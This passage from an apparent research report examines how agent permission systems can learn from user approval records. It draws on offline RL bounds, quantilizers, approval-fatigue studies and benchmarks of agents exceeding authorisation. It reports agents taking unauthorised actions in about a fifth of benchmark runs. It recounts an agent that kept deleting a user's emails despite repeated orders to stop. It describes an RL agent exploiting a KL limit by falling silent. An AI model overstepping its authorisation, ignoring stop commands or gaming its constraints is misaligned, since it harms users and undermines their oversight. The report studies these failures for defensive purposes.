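$$\{\tilde a:\lVert\tilde a-a\rVert\le\epsilon\ \text{ for some }(s,a)\in\mathcal D\}$$

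They prove that these neighbourhoods together match the support to within ε, with probability at least 1 − δ, if the number of recorded actions in that situation is at least

$$n\ge\frac{1}{C_0(\epsilon/2)^d}\left(\log N+\log\frac1\delta\right)$$

Here *d* is the number of dimensions an action has, *N* is the number of balls of radius ε/2 needed to cover the support, and *C*₀ is a constant that is smaller when parts of the support are rare.

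Halving the radius multiplies the first factor by 2^d, and *N* grows too. The amount of data that the theorem requires therefore grows at least 4 times in two dimensions, 256 times in eight and over a million times in 20. Smaller samples may be enough in practice, because the theorem's amount is sufficient but not necessary. But text is often represented by lists of hundreds of numbers, and no approval record could supply the data that the theorem requires in that many dimensions.

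Small departures can also take the agent into new situations. Suppose that changing an action by a distance *x* changes the probabilities of what happens next by at most *Kx*. Mao and colleagues prove that for any deterministic policy within the neighbourhoods, there is a policy using only recorded actions that visits much the same situations. The total variation distance between the situations the two visit is at most

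$$\frac{\gamma K\epsilon}{2(1-\gamma)}$$

With *K* at 1 and ε at 0.1, the bound is 0.05 when γ is 0.5. When γ is 0.9, which roughly means looking ten steps ahead, the bound is 0.45, so the agent may spend up to 45 percentage points more of its time in situations that the cautious policy avoids. Once γ exceeds about 0.95, the bound is above 1 and no longer limits how much time the agent can spend in those situations.

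In simulated tasks, Mao and colleagues' algorithm averaged 79.6 on the 15 running and hopping datasets and 73.6 in the six mazes, better than any of the nine algorithms they compared it with. As the neighbourhood radius grew, performance rose and then fell, and in some runs the value estimates grew without limit.

The algorithm also varies the radius, searching widely around recorded actions that did badly, where there is more to gain, and staying close to those that did well. A permission system should not copy this, because the assistant would then have the most freedom around the actions with the worst results.

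### Inside and outside the convex hull

Li, Zhan and colleagues (2022), in *When Data Geometry Meets Deep Function*, argue that Q-functions learned by neural networks are fairly accurate inside the convex hull of the data and unreliable far outside it. The *convex hull* of a set of points contains every weighted average of them. In two dimensions, it is the area inside a rubber band stretched around the points.

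Their first test was a walk along a line from −10 to 10, with steps of up to 1 in either direction and a higher reward closer to 10. They trained networks on datasets of 200 steps with gaps in different places, then compared the estimated Q-values with the true ones. Errors tended to be small inside the hull and near its edges, and larger further out.

They also proved a bound for an idealised kind of very wide network. If *x* is a new situation-action pair, *x*₀ the nearest recorded one and *d* the distance between them, then

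$$|Q(x)-Q(x_0)|\le C\left(\sqrt{\min(\lVert x\rVert,\lVert x_0\rVert)}\,\sqrt d+2d\right)$$

where *C* is a constant. Inside the hull *d* can't exceed the width of the data, while outside it can grow much larger. However, the bound compares two of the network's own estimates. It shows that the network gives similar scores to nearby points, which helps only if their true values are similar too. If the true values differ sharply, the same property makes an error certain.

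A harder test used simulated mazes. Li and colleagues removed the data from two small areas on the route to the goal, about a tenth of the total. They compared conservative Q-learning (CQL) and IQL, which learns only from recorded actions, with their own algorithm, DOGE, which keeps actions within a learned distance of the data:

| Maze data | CQL | IQL | DOGE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medium, first set | 65.2 → 10.7 | 70.4 → 10.2 | 80.6 → 33.2 |
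| Medium, second set | 54.0 → 8.5 | 74.6 → 7.6 | 77.6 → 40.2 |
| Large, first set | 18.8 → 0 | 43.5 → 1.0 | 48.2 → 22.4 |
| Large, second set | 31.6 → 0 | 45.6 → 5.2 | 36.4 → 14.6 |

CQL and IQL lost at least 84 per cent of their scores. DOGE lost 48 to 60 per cent, so some extrapolation helped, though its results varied widely from run to run. Two methods based on disagreement among many Q-networks scored zero in all six mazes even with the full data.

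Mazes are a favourable case because a corridor with missing data usually continues in the same direction. Even in mazes, the best method lost about half its score when a tenth of the data was missing.

### When one changed recipient reverses the answer

These results depend on smoothness, which means that similar actions have similar outcomes. Robot movements are mostly smooth, but a user's answers can change abruptly from one action to a similar one. She may let the agent send a contract to her client but refuse to let it send the same contract to the client's competitor.

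When CORA's developers removed the proposed action from the risk model's input, leaving only the phone screen and the user's goal, the model could no longer distinguish a harmless tap on "Cancel" from an irreversible tap on "Confirm Transfer", which may be a centimetre away.

The drift bound still holds when such jumps occur, but it can become too loose to restrict anything. If the distance between two email addresses is the share of characters that differ, changing one character of a 25-character address is a distance of 0.04. If that change sends the message to a stranger, what happens next may be completely different, so *K* must be at least 25. With ε at 0.04 and γ at 0.9, the bound is 4.5, while the largest possible difference is 1.

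Convex hulls work no better. If the user has approved payments to her landlord of £50 for keys and £900 for rent, a payment of £600 lies inside the hull, even though she doesn't owe that amount. With recipients, there is no meaningful sense in which one lies between two others.

It would be sensible for the assistant to require an exact match in fields where a small change can reverse the answer, such as recipients, accounts, commands and files, and to allow some variation in others, such as the wording of an email or the length of an edit. Rahman and colleagues' roles are a good starting point because they separate targets, credentials and commands from ordinary content. In their tests on agents under attack, separate thresholds for each role held up better under changed conditions than a single threshold. No experiment here has tested exact matching for some fields and a radius of allowed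 variation for others on real approval records, so this proposal is only an argument. Content can also matter more than it seems. For example, adding someone's salary to an email to a colleague changes what the email discloses.

### When to act and when to ask

Whether a given chance of refusal is acceptable depends on what a mistake costs. Let *U* be an upper bound on the chance that the user would refuse, *c*_wrong the cost of an unwanted action and *c*_ask the cost of a question. The assistant should act without asking only if

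$$U\cdot c_{\text{wrong}}<c_{\text{ask}}$$

The left side is an upper bound on the expected cost of acting. *Act or Escalate?* (DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju, 2026) proves the version of this rule that uses the true probability of error instead of an upper bound. If the agent's confidence is accurate, it minimises expected cost by acting when its chance of being right is at least 1 − *c*_ask/*c*_wrong and asking otherwise. Using an upper bound makes the rule pessimistic, so the agent asks more often when there are few answers.

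Suppose a question takes the user 20 seconds. If undoing an unwanted action takes about 17 minutes, that is 50 times as long as the question, and *U* must be below 2 per cent. If repairing the damage takes 28 hours, that is 5,000 times as long, and *U* must be below 0.02 per cent.

The Beta calculation used for VEPA's rules converts these limits into numbers of answers. With no refusals and 95 per cent confidence, the number of approvals required is roughly

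$$n\approx\frac{3\,c_{\text{wrong}}}{c_{\text{ask}}}$$

That is about 150 approvals in a row for a ratio of 50, and about 15,000 for a ratio of 5,000. Applied to the office assistant's existing record, the rule gives:

| Kind of action | 95% bound on refusal | Act only if a mistake costs less than |
|---|---|---|
| Email to a colleague | 0.99% | 100 questions |
| Edit in a project folder | 10% | 10 questions |
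| File sent to an outside client | 35% | 3 questions |
| Deletion | 80% | 1.25 questions |

Routine emails to colleagues pass easily. An unwanted edit probably takes more than three minutes to find and correct, so the assistant should keep asking about edits for now.

The rule considers only the present decision. An answer also adds to the record and may make later questions unnecessary, so asking is worth a little more than the formula suggests, especially early on. *Knowing When to Ask for Help* (2026), which studies when an agent should hand a task to a stronger model, derives both a threshold of this kind and one that also accounts for later decisions, and finds in simulations that they differ. It also proves that the method's success depends on how accurately the agent estimates its own chance of success.

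Language models are unreliable at making this estimate. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju gave eight models tasks based on records of human decisions, such as whether a lender approved a loan. Each model predicted the decision, then either acted on its prediction or handed the case over to a person. In 201 of 304 combinations of model and condition, the model overestimated its accuracy. The models also differed widely in when they handed cases over. GPT-5-mini handed over half of its cases when its predictions were about 53 per cent accurate, while four other models reached that rate when theirs were above 91 per cent accurate. Larger models were not consistently more cautious.

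The model Qwen3.5-9B made the correct choice 62.0 per cent of the time. Telling it that an error was four times as bad as asking a question raised this only to 63.9 per cent, and letting it reason at length as well raised it to 78.8. After training on worked examples of how to weigh errors against questions, it chose almost perfectly when the prompt stated how accurate its prediction was likely to be, but its score fell to about 84 per cent without that figure. A model can therefore learn the calculation easily, but it needs a trustworthy error rate from elsewhere. For permissions, the surrounding software can calculate that rate from the record and apply the rule itself.

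### Actions that nobody can undo

Irreversible actions usually have a much higher cost ratio, and the number of approvals they need rises with it. If the assistant makes 400 requests a month and ten of them are deletions, collecting 15,000 answers about deletions would take 125 years, and the user would have to approve every one. By then, most of the answers would be too old to be evidence of what the current user wants.

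Even 15,000 approvals would support a bound only for deletions in general. If one deletion in a hundred concerns a shared folder, a 0.02 per cent bound for all deletions still permits a rate of 2 per cent for shared folders, according to the formula from Rahman and colleagues. Meeting the 0.02 per cent bound for shared folders alone would take about 1.5 million deletions.

Software with a wrong rule also repeats its mistake. If it can make the mistake ten times before anyone notices, the cost in the formula should be ten times as high. When people can undo the actions, they can often reverse all ten at once.

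Making an action reversible is usually more practical than collecting more approvals. If the agent moves a folder to a store that keeps it for 30 days instead of deleting it, a mistake might be only as bad as asking 50 questions rather than 5,000, and the approvals required might fall from 15,000 to 150. Delaying an email by ten minutes has a similar effect, as long as someone checks the outbox. This follows from the cost rule, but how much less harm a mistake does depends on how soon people notice it.

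An email to a colleague is also irreversible once she has read it, but an unnecessary one does little harm, so 300 approvals are enough to let the agent send such emails without asking. Counting approvals can therefore justify irreversible actions when a mistake would do no more harm than asking perhaps a few hundred questions. Sending the payroll file to the wrong accountant would expose every employee's salary, and nobody can put a reliable upper limit on the harm. No realistic number of approvals can justify sending it unless the agent asks first or has explicit permission that names the file and the recipient.

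## When each step looks approved but the whole does not

A permission check covers one action at a time. The office assistant's user has approved dozens of edits to project files and hundreds of emails to colleagues. If the assistant copies salary figures into a project document and then emails the document to a colleague, both steps look like ones she has approved, but together they disclose everyone's pay. ConLeash's sensitivity labels could catch this because they follow data from file to file. AgentGuardian's graph of tool order could also catch it if the agent had never taken the two steps in that order. Other departures from approved behaviour are harder to catch because they build up from small errors, or because the agent does familiar things in an unfamiliar situation.

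### Small errors over a long task

Suppose each step of a task has a 1 per cent chance of leaving the approved region. If the steps are independent, the chance that at least one of *T* steps does so is

$$1-(1-0.01)^T$$

which is about 10 per cent for ten steps and 63 per cent for a hundred. Goldman (2026), in *AI agents that do your work while you sleep sound great*, quotes a former OpenAI engineer, Shyamal Anadkat, who said that a system with 95 per cent accuracy on single steps "becomes chaotic" over 20. On the same assumption of independence, it would get all 20 steps right 36 per cent of the time.

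In practice, an error in one step changes the situation for the steps that follow, so the steps are not independent. If the assistant moves a current budget into the archive by mistake and later clears the archive of old files, deleting the budget looks like routine work.

*Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) gives a simple version of the argument for the worst case, in which a learner never gets back on track. If ε is the chance of an error at each step, the first error comes at step *t* with probability ε(1 − ε)^(t−1), and it spoils that step and all the later ones. The expected number of spoiled steps is therefore

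$$\sum_{t=1}^{T}\epsilon(1-\epsilon)^{t-1}(T-t+1)\;\approx\;\tfrac12\,\epsilon T^2$$

where the approximation holds while ε*T* is small. With an error rate of 1 per cent, a ten-step task loses about half a step and a hundred-step task loses 37. The task is ten times as long, but the loss is about 70 times as large. This is where the square comes from in the theorem that Levine and colleagues reproduce.

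### Corrections in the learner's own situations

The classic remedy is an algorithm called DAgger, which Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, introduced. It works as follows:

1. An expert performs the task, and the learner trains to imitate the expert.
2. The learner performs the task itself. For every situation that comes up, the expert states what the right action would have been.
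3. The learner adds these answers to the data and retrains on all of it. Steps 2 and 3 then repeat.

If the learner errs at a rate of ε in the situations its own policy leads to, its total penalty over *T* steps exceeds the expert's by at most *uT*ε, where *u* is the most that one wrong action can add if the expert takes over straight afterwards. For 100 steps, an error rate of 1 per cent and a *u* of 2, this bound is 2, compared with 100 for plain imitation, whose bound is *T*²ε.

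Ross and colleagues tested DAgger on a racing game in which a kart can fall off the track. Plain imitation of a human driver did not improve with more data, because the driver's laps were much alike and included no recoveries from mistakes. After 15 rounds of training with DAgger, the kart never fell off. In a Mario game, the plain imitator often got stuck against obstacles because the expert had always jumped from a distance, so the data had no examples of what to do right next to one.

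The improvement depends on *u* being small. A bad email draft does little harm if someone corrects it at once. But if the agent deletes the only copy of a folder, an expert who takes over can't restore it. In that case *u* may be as large as *T*, and the bound is no better than for plain imitation.

According to *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning*, no algorithm can avoid the quadratic growth without further assumptions, even if it can question the expert. But the necessary assumptions may be milder than researchers had thought. Foster, Block and Misra (2024) proved in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* that the error of plain imitation can grow only in proportion to the task's length. This requires the logarithmic loss that is standard for language models, an expert who always does the same thing in the same situation, and a single policy for all steps that the learner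 can represent. If the expert's choices vary, as when a user answers the same request differently on different days, quadratic growth can return unless mistakes are recoverable.

A language-model agent responds to the whole history of its run, including its own earlier reasoning and actions. *Imitation Learning for Multi-turn LM Agents via On-policy Expert Corrections* (2025) points out that the agent can therefore drift even when the files it works on look normal. The paper's remedy is to have a stronger model take over from the agent at a random point in the run.

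In *Revisiting DAgger in the Era of LLM-Agents*, Li, Qiang and colleagues (2026) trained two small coding models. At each turn, either the model being trained or a larger teacher acted, and the teacher's share fell as training went on. The teacher also supplied the right action for every turn. The trained models solved 27.3 and 29.8 per cent of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, a standard set of software faults, beating the best competing method by 3.9 and 3.6 percentage points. That method also trained on the student's own runs, so these margins don't measure how much such training helps by itself.

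These experiments taught agents to complete tasks, so they apply to permissions only by analogy. They suggest that answers the user gave while checking everything are weak evidence about an agent working alone, because its unchecked steps create situations she never saw. The agent should keep asking her about a sample of steps in the middle of its long runs. But it would learn less from her answers than an agent learns from DAgger's expert, because a refusal doesn't identify the right action.

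### Staying close to an imitation

A density constraint can also cover a whole task. A developer trains a model to imitate trusted behaviour and lets the agent differ from it only by a limited total amount. Developers commonly do this when they train language models by reinforcement learning. The usual measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the agent's policy π and the imitation β:

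$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\beta)=\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\log\frac{\pi(a_1,\dots,a_T)}{\beta(a_1,\dots,a_T)}\right]$$

If the imitation shows some behaviour in one task out of *N*, an agent can show it in every task while diverging from the imitation by log *N* nats. A limit of 10 nats therefore allows a behaviour that occurs once in 22,000 tasks to occur in all of them.

That would be acceptable if the imitation gave practically no probability to things the trusted person would never do. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024), in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, argue that we can't rely on this. Training pushes the imitation to give high probability to what the person did, but pushes much less against giving some probability to what she never did. Suppose she never sends payroll files to strangers, but the imitation does so 0.5 per cent of the time. By the measure used in training, the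 imitation is only 0.005 nats away from her. An agent that copies the imitation exactly is 0 nats away from it, but the agent's divergence from the person is infinite, because it sometimes does what she never would.

The problem is worst in new situations. An ideal predictor keeps every hypothesis that fits the record and gives simpler ones more weight. One hypothesis might be that the user behaves as she always has until the company's first audit, and from then on does whatever earns the agent the most reward. Before the first audit, this fits the record exactly as well as the sensible hypothesis that she will go on as before. The data can't count against it, so it loses weight only for being more complicated. If describing the extra clause takes Δ bits, its weight relative to the sensible hypothesis is at least

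$$2^{-\Delta}$$

For 20 bits, that is about one in a million. An agent can wait for the audit and then switch to maximising reward, for a one-off penalty of roughly 20 bits, or 14 nats. Cohen and colleagues prove a general version of this, with a bound that does not depend on how much data the predictor has seen. More data only makes simple unprecedented events rarer, and extremely slowly.

They then looked for the effect in a real model, Mixtral. An agent built on it played a teacher in a conversation and earned reward when the student's replies sounded positive. Mixtral also played the student and served as the imitation. When allowed to diverge from the imitation by up to 20 nats over the whole conversation, the agent learned to say nothing. The student then said nothing either, and an empty reply earned a neutral score of 0.5. Most of the divergence came at the start, and once both sides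 had fallen silent, staying silent added little. With a limit of 10 nats, the agent did the same with moderate success.

Longer conversations had the same total budget, so the average divergence per word was lower. Yet the agent was silent about as often as before with a 10-nat budget, and more often with a 20-nat budget. A low average divergence can therefore hide a complete change of behaviour that happens early. Another language model preferred the original Mixtral teacher to the 10-nat agent in 84.7 per cent of comparisons, and to the 20-nat agent in 88.7 per cent.

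The experiment is small, with three or four training runs for each budget, and the researchers discarded one run because the agent had learned too little. As they acknowledge, it doesn't confirm the theorem, which concerns an ideal predictor that nobody can build. But it shows an agent finding a simple behaviour that the imitation had failed to rule out, then keeping it up while using almost no more of its budget.

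### An imitator that asks when unsure

Cohen and colleagues propose a more cautious imitation. It keeps a set of models of the trusted person that are all still plausible, and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them gives it. The probabilities then add up to less than 1, and the imitator asks for help with the remaining probability. For the payroll file, three plausible models of the user might look like this:

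| Action | Model A | Model B | Model C | Cautious imitation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Send the file to the accountant | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Pass the request to the payroll manager | 0.4 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.4 |
| Ask for help | – | – | – | 0.6 |

Under one plausible model, the user would never send the file, so the cautious imitator never sends it either. If the set of plausible models includes the true model of the user, the imitator never gives an action more probability than the user would. An agent that stays within a given number of nats of the imitator is then at least as close to the user. The set includes the true model with high probability if the designer makes it large enough.

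The imitator also asks less often as it learns. If you cube its probability of asking at each step and add up the results over all time, the total is finite, so the imitator can't keep asking one time in ten for ever.

Nobody knows how to compute this imitation for a real language model. Several models trained on the same data could stand in for the set, but Cohen and colleagues are reluctant to recommend this where a catastrophe is possible, because all the models might miss the description that matters. For permissions, the proposal is a theoretical argument for asking in new situations, and its guarantee does not yet cover any working system.

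### Sampling from the best of trusted behaviour

A *quantilizer* limits how much more likely any single action can become. Jessica Taylor proposed it at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), and MIRI's *New paper* (2015) summarises the idea. The agent starts from a trusted distribution of actions γ, for example actions weighted by how likely a person is to take them. It ranks them by estimated benefit and picks at random from the best fraction *q*. No action becomes more than 1/*q* times as likely as before, so for any harm *c* that is never negative,

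$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{quantilizer}}[c]\le\frac1q\,\mathbb{E}_{\gamma}[c]$$

Suppose trusted staff lose an important file in one task out of 10,000. An agent that picks at random from the best tenth of their ways of working will lose one in no more than one task out of 1,000. The bound holds even if every harmful action is in the best tenth, and the agent doesn't need to know which actions are harmful.

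A KL limit is much weaker for rare harms. This quantilizer's divergence from the staff's behaviour is log 10, or about 2.3 nats. An agent free to diverge by the same amount in any way could lose a file in 32 per cent of tasks.

Quantilizing each step separately doesn't limit harm as tightly over a sequence of steps, though. Suppose the assistant causes harm only if it opens the payroll file, copies figures from it and emails the copy. If trusted staff do each of these independently 1 per cent of the time, they do all three once in a million tasks. An agent that quantilizes each step separately, with *q* at 0.1, can do each up to 10 per cent of the time and all three once in a thousand tasks. This makes harm a thousand times as likely, although each step stays within the tenfold limit. Picking from the best tenth of complete plans would restore that limit, but the agent would then need a trusted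 distribution of complete plans. *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* extends the method to tasks with many steps and gives an efficient algorithm, but it assumes that costs are independent, which isn't true of the three payroll steps.

In *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, Carey (2019) examined what happens when the agent's score leaves out benefits as well as harms. Staff may take risks that pay off in ways the score doesn't measure, so their behaviour looks fine on average. A quantilizer may keep the risks and drop the benefits. The guarantee therefore holds only if the unmeasured benefits are limited.

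His experiments used a car between two hills, a hopping robot and video pinball, each with a flawed score. In all three, quantilizers did better than agents that maximised the score. A quantilizer with *q* at 0.01 did much better than plain imitation on the robot, but quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation on the other two tasks, including pinball, the only task where the guarantee applied. The results may not have matched the theory because the quantilizers had to learn from a limited number of recorded games.

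For permissions, the trusted distribution would have to come only from approved actions. If it came from a learned imitation of them, the imitation's errors would grow too. For example, an action that the user would never take, but that the imitation takes once in a thousand tasks, could then occur once in a hundred.

### Overreach on ordinary tasks

AuthorizationBench tests whether agents stay within what a user authorised over a whole task. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization*, built its 286 tasks from 44 documented cases of agents exceeding their instructions. Each task has an instruction, criteria for completing it, and a list of actions the instruction does not authorise. In one, a user asks an agent to find the cause of a programming error and permits it to consult a forum. The agent oversteps if it posts a reply from the user's account,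 even if it then reports the right fix. Because being able to take an action doesn't imply permission to take it, the test software leaves unauthorised actions technically possible.

The researchers ran four models at two levels of reasoning effort in three kinds of agent software, for a total of 6,864 runs. Agents took unauthorised actions in 19.2 per cent of runs, and the averages for individual models ranged from 15.4 to 23.7 per cent. The rate was almost the same in completed runs, at 19.1 per cent, so finishing the task did not indicate that an agent had stayed within bounds. Higher reasoning effort made almost no difference overall.

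In 87 pairs of tasks, one version contained a malicious instruction planted in the agent's surroundings, and the other put the agent under some ordinary pressure instead. The agents overstepped more often under ordinary pressure:

| Model | Malicious instruction | Ordinary pressure |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 11.7% | 18.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 17.2% | 25.1% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 16.5% | 21.6% |
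| GLM 5.3 | 24.9% | 28.7% |
| All | 17.6% | 23.5% |

The difference is statistically significant overall and for every model except GLM 5.3. Zhang and colleagues suggest that safety training may teach models to avoid harmful outcomes more than to respect the limits of an instruction. A filter for attacks would miss the ordinary cases, which involve no attack.

Agents that asked the user something before finishing overstepped in 14.0 per cent of runs, compared with 21.6 per cent for the rest. The difference remained after controlling for the model, software, reasoning effort and type of work. It could still be partly due to the tasks, if agents ask more often when the limit is easier to notice.

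These rates don't measure how often agents overstep in daily use, because every task contains a known temptation. But the benchmark counts only the unauthorised actions on each task's list, and each run lasted at most five minutes. Longer tasks would give agents more chances to overstep, but the benchmark can't show how quickly the rate rises with task length.

### From a test inbox to a real one

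In February 2026 Summer Yue, who works on AI alignment at Meta, lost a large number of emails to her own agent. The agent ran on OpenClaw, software for long-running personal agents. According to Goldman, she had tried the same workflow in a test inbox for weeks and it had worked well. In a post that Willison (2026) reproduces, Yue wrote that she had asked the agent to suggest what to archive or delete and had told it "don't action until I tell you to".

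Her real inbox was much larger, and processing it triggered compaction, in which the software condenses earlier parts of a long session because the model can take in only a limited amount of text. Yue wrote that her instruction was lost during compaction. The agent then started deleting emails. Her screenshot shows a command to bin everything older than 15 February that was not on a list of emails to keep. She told it three times in three minutes to stop, but it kept going, so she ran to the computer to halt it.

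Goldman reports that the agent deleted the entire inbox, while the OECD's *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent* (2026), an AI-written summary, puts the loss at hundreds of emails. The explanation comes from Yue herself and is incomplete. Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* quotes her as saying she had earlier removed every instruction to "be proactive" that she could find, but might have missed one.

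If her account is right, the agent was searching, archiving and deleting as usual, but in an unfamiliar situation. The inbox was larger, and as a result the text the model was working from no longer contained her condition. The weeks of good behaviour were evidence only about small inboxes. A record that listed only the type of each action would not have shown these changes, and a longer trial in the same test inbox would have made the agent look safer without testing the case that went wrong.

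Individual checks would still have helped, provided they did not depend on the model's memory. If the software around the agent had required a click before every deletion, that requirement would still have applied after the model lost the instruction. But if the trial had led Yue to set a standing rule allowing deletions, each one would have passed the check. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf*, studied 695 documented incidents with AI agents and found some in which people had stopped supervising while the system was still working as expected.

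A limit on the whole run would cover this case too. The software could count deletions and stop to ask before the eleventh, regardless of what the agent remembers or how routine each deletion looks. It would have to count emails rather than commands, since the command in Yue's screenshot could have removed thousands at once. The limit would also interrupt someone who does want to clear out a large inbox, but answering one question about 5,000 emails is better than losing the ones she needs.

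## When recorded approvals are poor evidence of consent

Nearly every method described so far treats an approval as evidence that a person looked at an action and accepted it. If people often click yes without reading, the approval record contains actions that nobody really accepted, and a system that learns from it will learn to take them.

### One dangerous command among routine ones

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), published in August, reports a direct test. A research vendor hired 1,053 paid testers for a coding study. They knew someone was evaluating them, but not what for. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command instead of the real one, and the vendor recorded the answer. The dangerous command never ran. Anthropic also gave the same commands to auto mode, Claude Code's automatic reviewer:

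| | Auto mode blocked | Auto mode allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The testers caught 13.6 per cent of the dangerous commands and auto mode caught 89 per cent. Testers who saw the command early in a session refused it about 17 per cent of the time, but those who had already answered 50 or more prompts refused it about 5 per cent of the time, while auto mode's rate stayed flat. Anthropic does not say whether it varied the timing at random, so some of the decline may be because people who tended to click faster were the ones who reached 50 prompts.

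Anthropic evaluated its own product in an announcement that made it the default. The announcement doesn't list the commands, so readers can't tell whether they were the kind that auto mode is best at catching. The testers also weren't working on their own projects, so they had nothing to lose if a command deleted something.

People can do better than 13.6 per cent. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* describes an experiment with 113 people in which those who had to approve every action blocked 59.6 per cent of the ones that went beyond the task. They answered only 18 prompts, which were in plain language and concerned things like bank transactions and private messages. The two studies differ in too many ways to show which difference mattered.

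### Approval rates in everyday use

Claude Code's users approve 97 per cent of permission prompts. This rate alone does not prove that they are careless, because most commands are harmless. Suppose one command in a hundred is dangerous and a user approves all the safe ones. Her approval rate is 99 per cent if she catches every dangerous command and 99.9 per cent if she catches only 13.6 per cent of them, so the rate hardly distinguishes a careful user from a careless one.

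Other figures from Anthropic suggest that habit plays a part. Users reject 39 per cent of the plans Claude presents, although someone may reject a plan because they prefer a different design. In June 2026, 49.5 per cent of active command-line users had created a rule allowing shell commands. Five per cent allowed every shell command, and another 43 per cent had rules for interpreters such as Python, which are nearly as broad because an interpreter can run any code. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks switched off.

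Amazon's coding agent, Kiro, has almost the same approval rate. *Introducing “Approve for me” in Kiro* (Giri and Raina, 2026) reports that over one week Kiro's command-line version asked for permission before 15.8 per cent of tool calls, and users approved 97.1 per cent of those requests. Users had turned off approvals altogether in 13.4 per cent of sessions. Giri and Raina, too, were introducing an automatic reviewer as the remedy.

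People who see many similar prompts stop reading them, a problem usually called approval fatigue. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), both Anthropic and the search company Perplexity have called it a core vulnerability. Of the software practitioners surveyed in *Let the Agent Do It?*, 33.6 per cent said they had become less careful about permission requests over time, and 20.6 per cent said they approved by default. One interviewee with three hours to deliver some work said he would not read anything. The study warns designers of adaptive permission systems not to treat repeated approvals as a lasting preference.

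Yu, Jia and colleagues found a similar trend in real projects (*Habituation at the Gate*, 2026). They followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code changes proposed by AI agents. From the first tenth of their reviews to the last, the approval rate rose from 27.9 to 42.4 per cent, while comments per review fell by 22 per cent. Approval of changes written by humans did not rise over the same months, so the reviewers had not become more lenient about everything. But Yu and colleagues did not directly measure the quality of the agents' code, so some of the extra approvals may have been deserved because the code had improved.

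### What a policy learns from such a record

If a developer trains a policy to imitate the testers' answers, it will allow about 86 per cent of the dangerous commands. A policy trained to give the most common answer will allow all of them. A support constraint does not help, because these commands are in the data. Deleting the commands the testers refused would remove only 143 of the 1,053.

The approved region is stricter, but dangerous commands can still enter it when tired users approve them. If the standard is 90 per cent approval, dangerous commands shown early in a session fail, because users approve about 83 per cent of them, but after 50 prompts the approval rate rises to about 95 per cent and they pass. In practice, the record would include dangerous commands as a small part of a broader class, such as "shell command", which passes easily.

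*Bias In, Bias Out?* (2019) identifies training a system to predict human decisions as one way algorithms inherit prejudice. A permission predictor is trained this way. Random errors partly cancel out over many answers, but errors from fatigue are nearly all approvals, so VEPA's good results with randomly flipped feedback are weak evidence that it would handle fatigue well.

*Hedwig* (2026), a system that learns when a coding agent should ask for input, can mistake frequent approval for a wish to be asked less. In its tests, a simulated developer approved 95 per cent of requests, and the system stopped asking about low-risk plans, though it still asked when there were signs of serious risk, such as security-sensitive files. Claude Code's real users approve an even higher share of their prompts, yet they reject 39 per cent of plans. If Hedwig responded the same way to their approvals of single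 commands, it would stop asking about low-risk plans, even though plans are what these users reject most often.

### Correcting for missed refusals

Let *q* be the true share of proposals that the user would refuse if she read them properly, and *c* the share of those that she actually catches. If she never refuses an action she wants, the refusal rate in the record is

$$q_{\text{recorded}}=c\,q\qquad\text{so}\qquad q=\frac{q_{\text{recorded}}}{c}$$

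For the office assistant's 300 approved emails, the 95 per cent upper bound on the refusal rate was 0.99 per cent. If the user were as inattentive as the testers, with *c* at 0.136, the upper bound on the rate of unwanted emails would be about 7 per cent. Showing that this rate is below 5 per cent would then take about 440 approvals in a row instead of 58.

The correction needs a value for *c*, which the record doesn't contain but planted test prompts could supply. The software would occasionally show the user a request that she ought to refuse, as Anthropic's vendor did, without ever running it. She would have to catch 28 in a row before we could be 95 per cent confident that she catches at least 90 per cent of them. If one prompt in every 50 is planted, that takes 1,400 prompts. Carelessness can be detected much sooner, because someone who catches 90 per cent would miss the first two only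 once in a hundred times. Planted prompts work only if they resemble real mistakes and the user can't recognise them, and no study in this report has tested them on permission records.

Count thresholds help less. Suppose a kind of action is always dangerous and the user approves it 86.4 per cent of the time. She has a 15 per cent chance of approving 13 in a row, which is enough for a rule under VEPA's settings, and a 0.02 per cent chance of approving 58 in a row. If her approval rate is 95 per cent, the rate late in the testers' sessions, these chances rise to 51 and 5 per cent. These figures also assume that each answer is independent, but a user who has stopped reading will approve all 58. A threshold also doesn't help when dangerous actions are grouped with safe ones in a broad class.

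### Signs of careful decisions

It is hard to give careful decisions more weight because it is hard to tell which decisions were careful. Using only answers from early in a session is not enough, because the testers approved about 83 per cent of dangerous commands even then.

Response time also seems to be a poor sign of whether someone considered their answer. In *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora* (Abdulmumin, Matloga and colleagues, 2026), three native speakers of Setswana labelled 3,565 tweets as positive, negative or neutral. On a scale where 100 is perfect agreement, their agreement fell from 92 in the first batch to 60 in the seventh. Two of them increasingly gave the same label many times in a row. But how fast they labelled a tweet did not predict whether they agreed on it, and their biggest increase in speed came early, while agreement was still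 high. The study measured agreement rather than accuracy, and labelling tweets differs from approving commands, but the result is a reason not to assume that slow answers are considered ones.

Reviewers' confidence and visible effort can mislead too. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) had 36 people complete programming tasks with an agent that sometimes introduced a defect. Participants readily found defects that caused a visible failure, but often missed the others while feeling highly confident. Many of those who missed a defect had run general checks that could not have revealed it, and these checks would appear in a log as active review.

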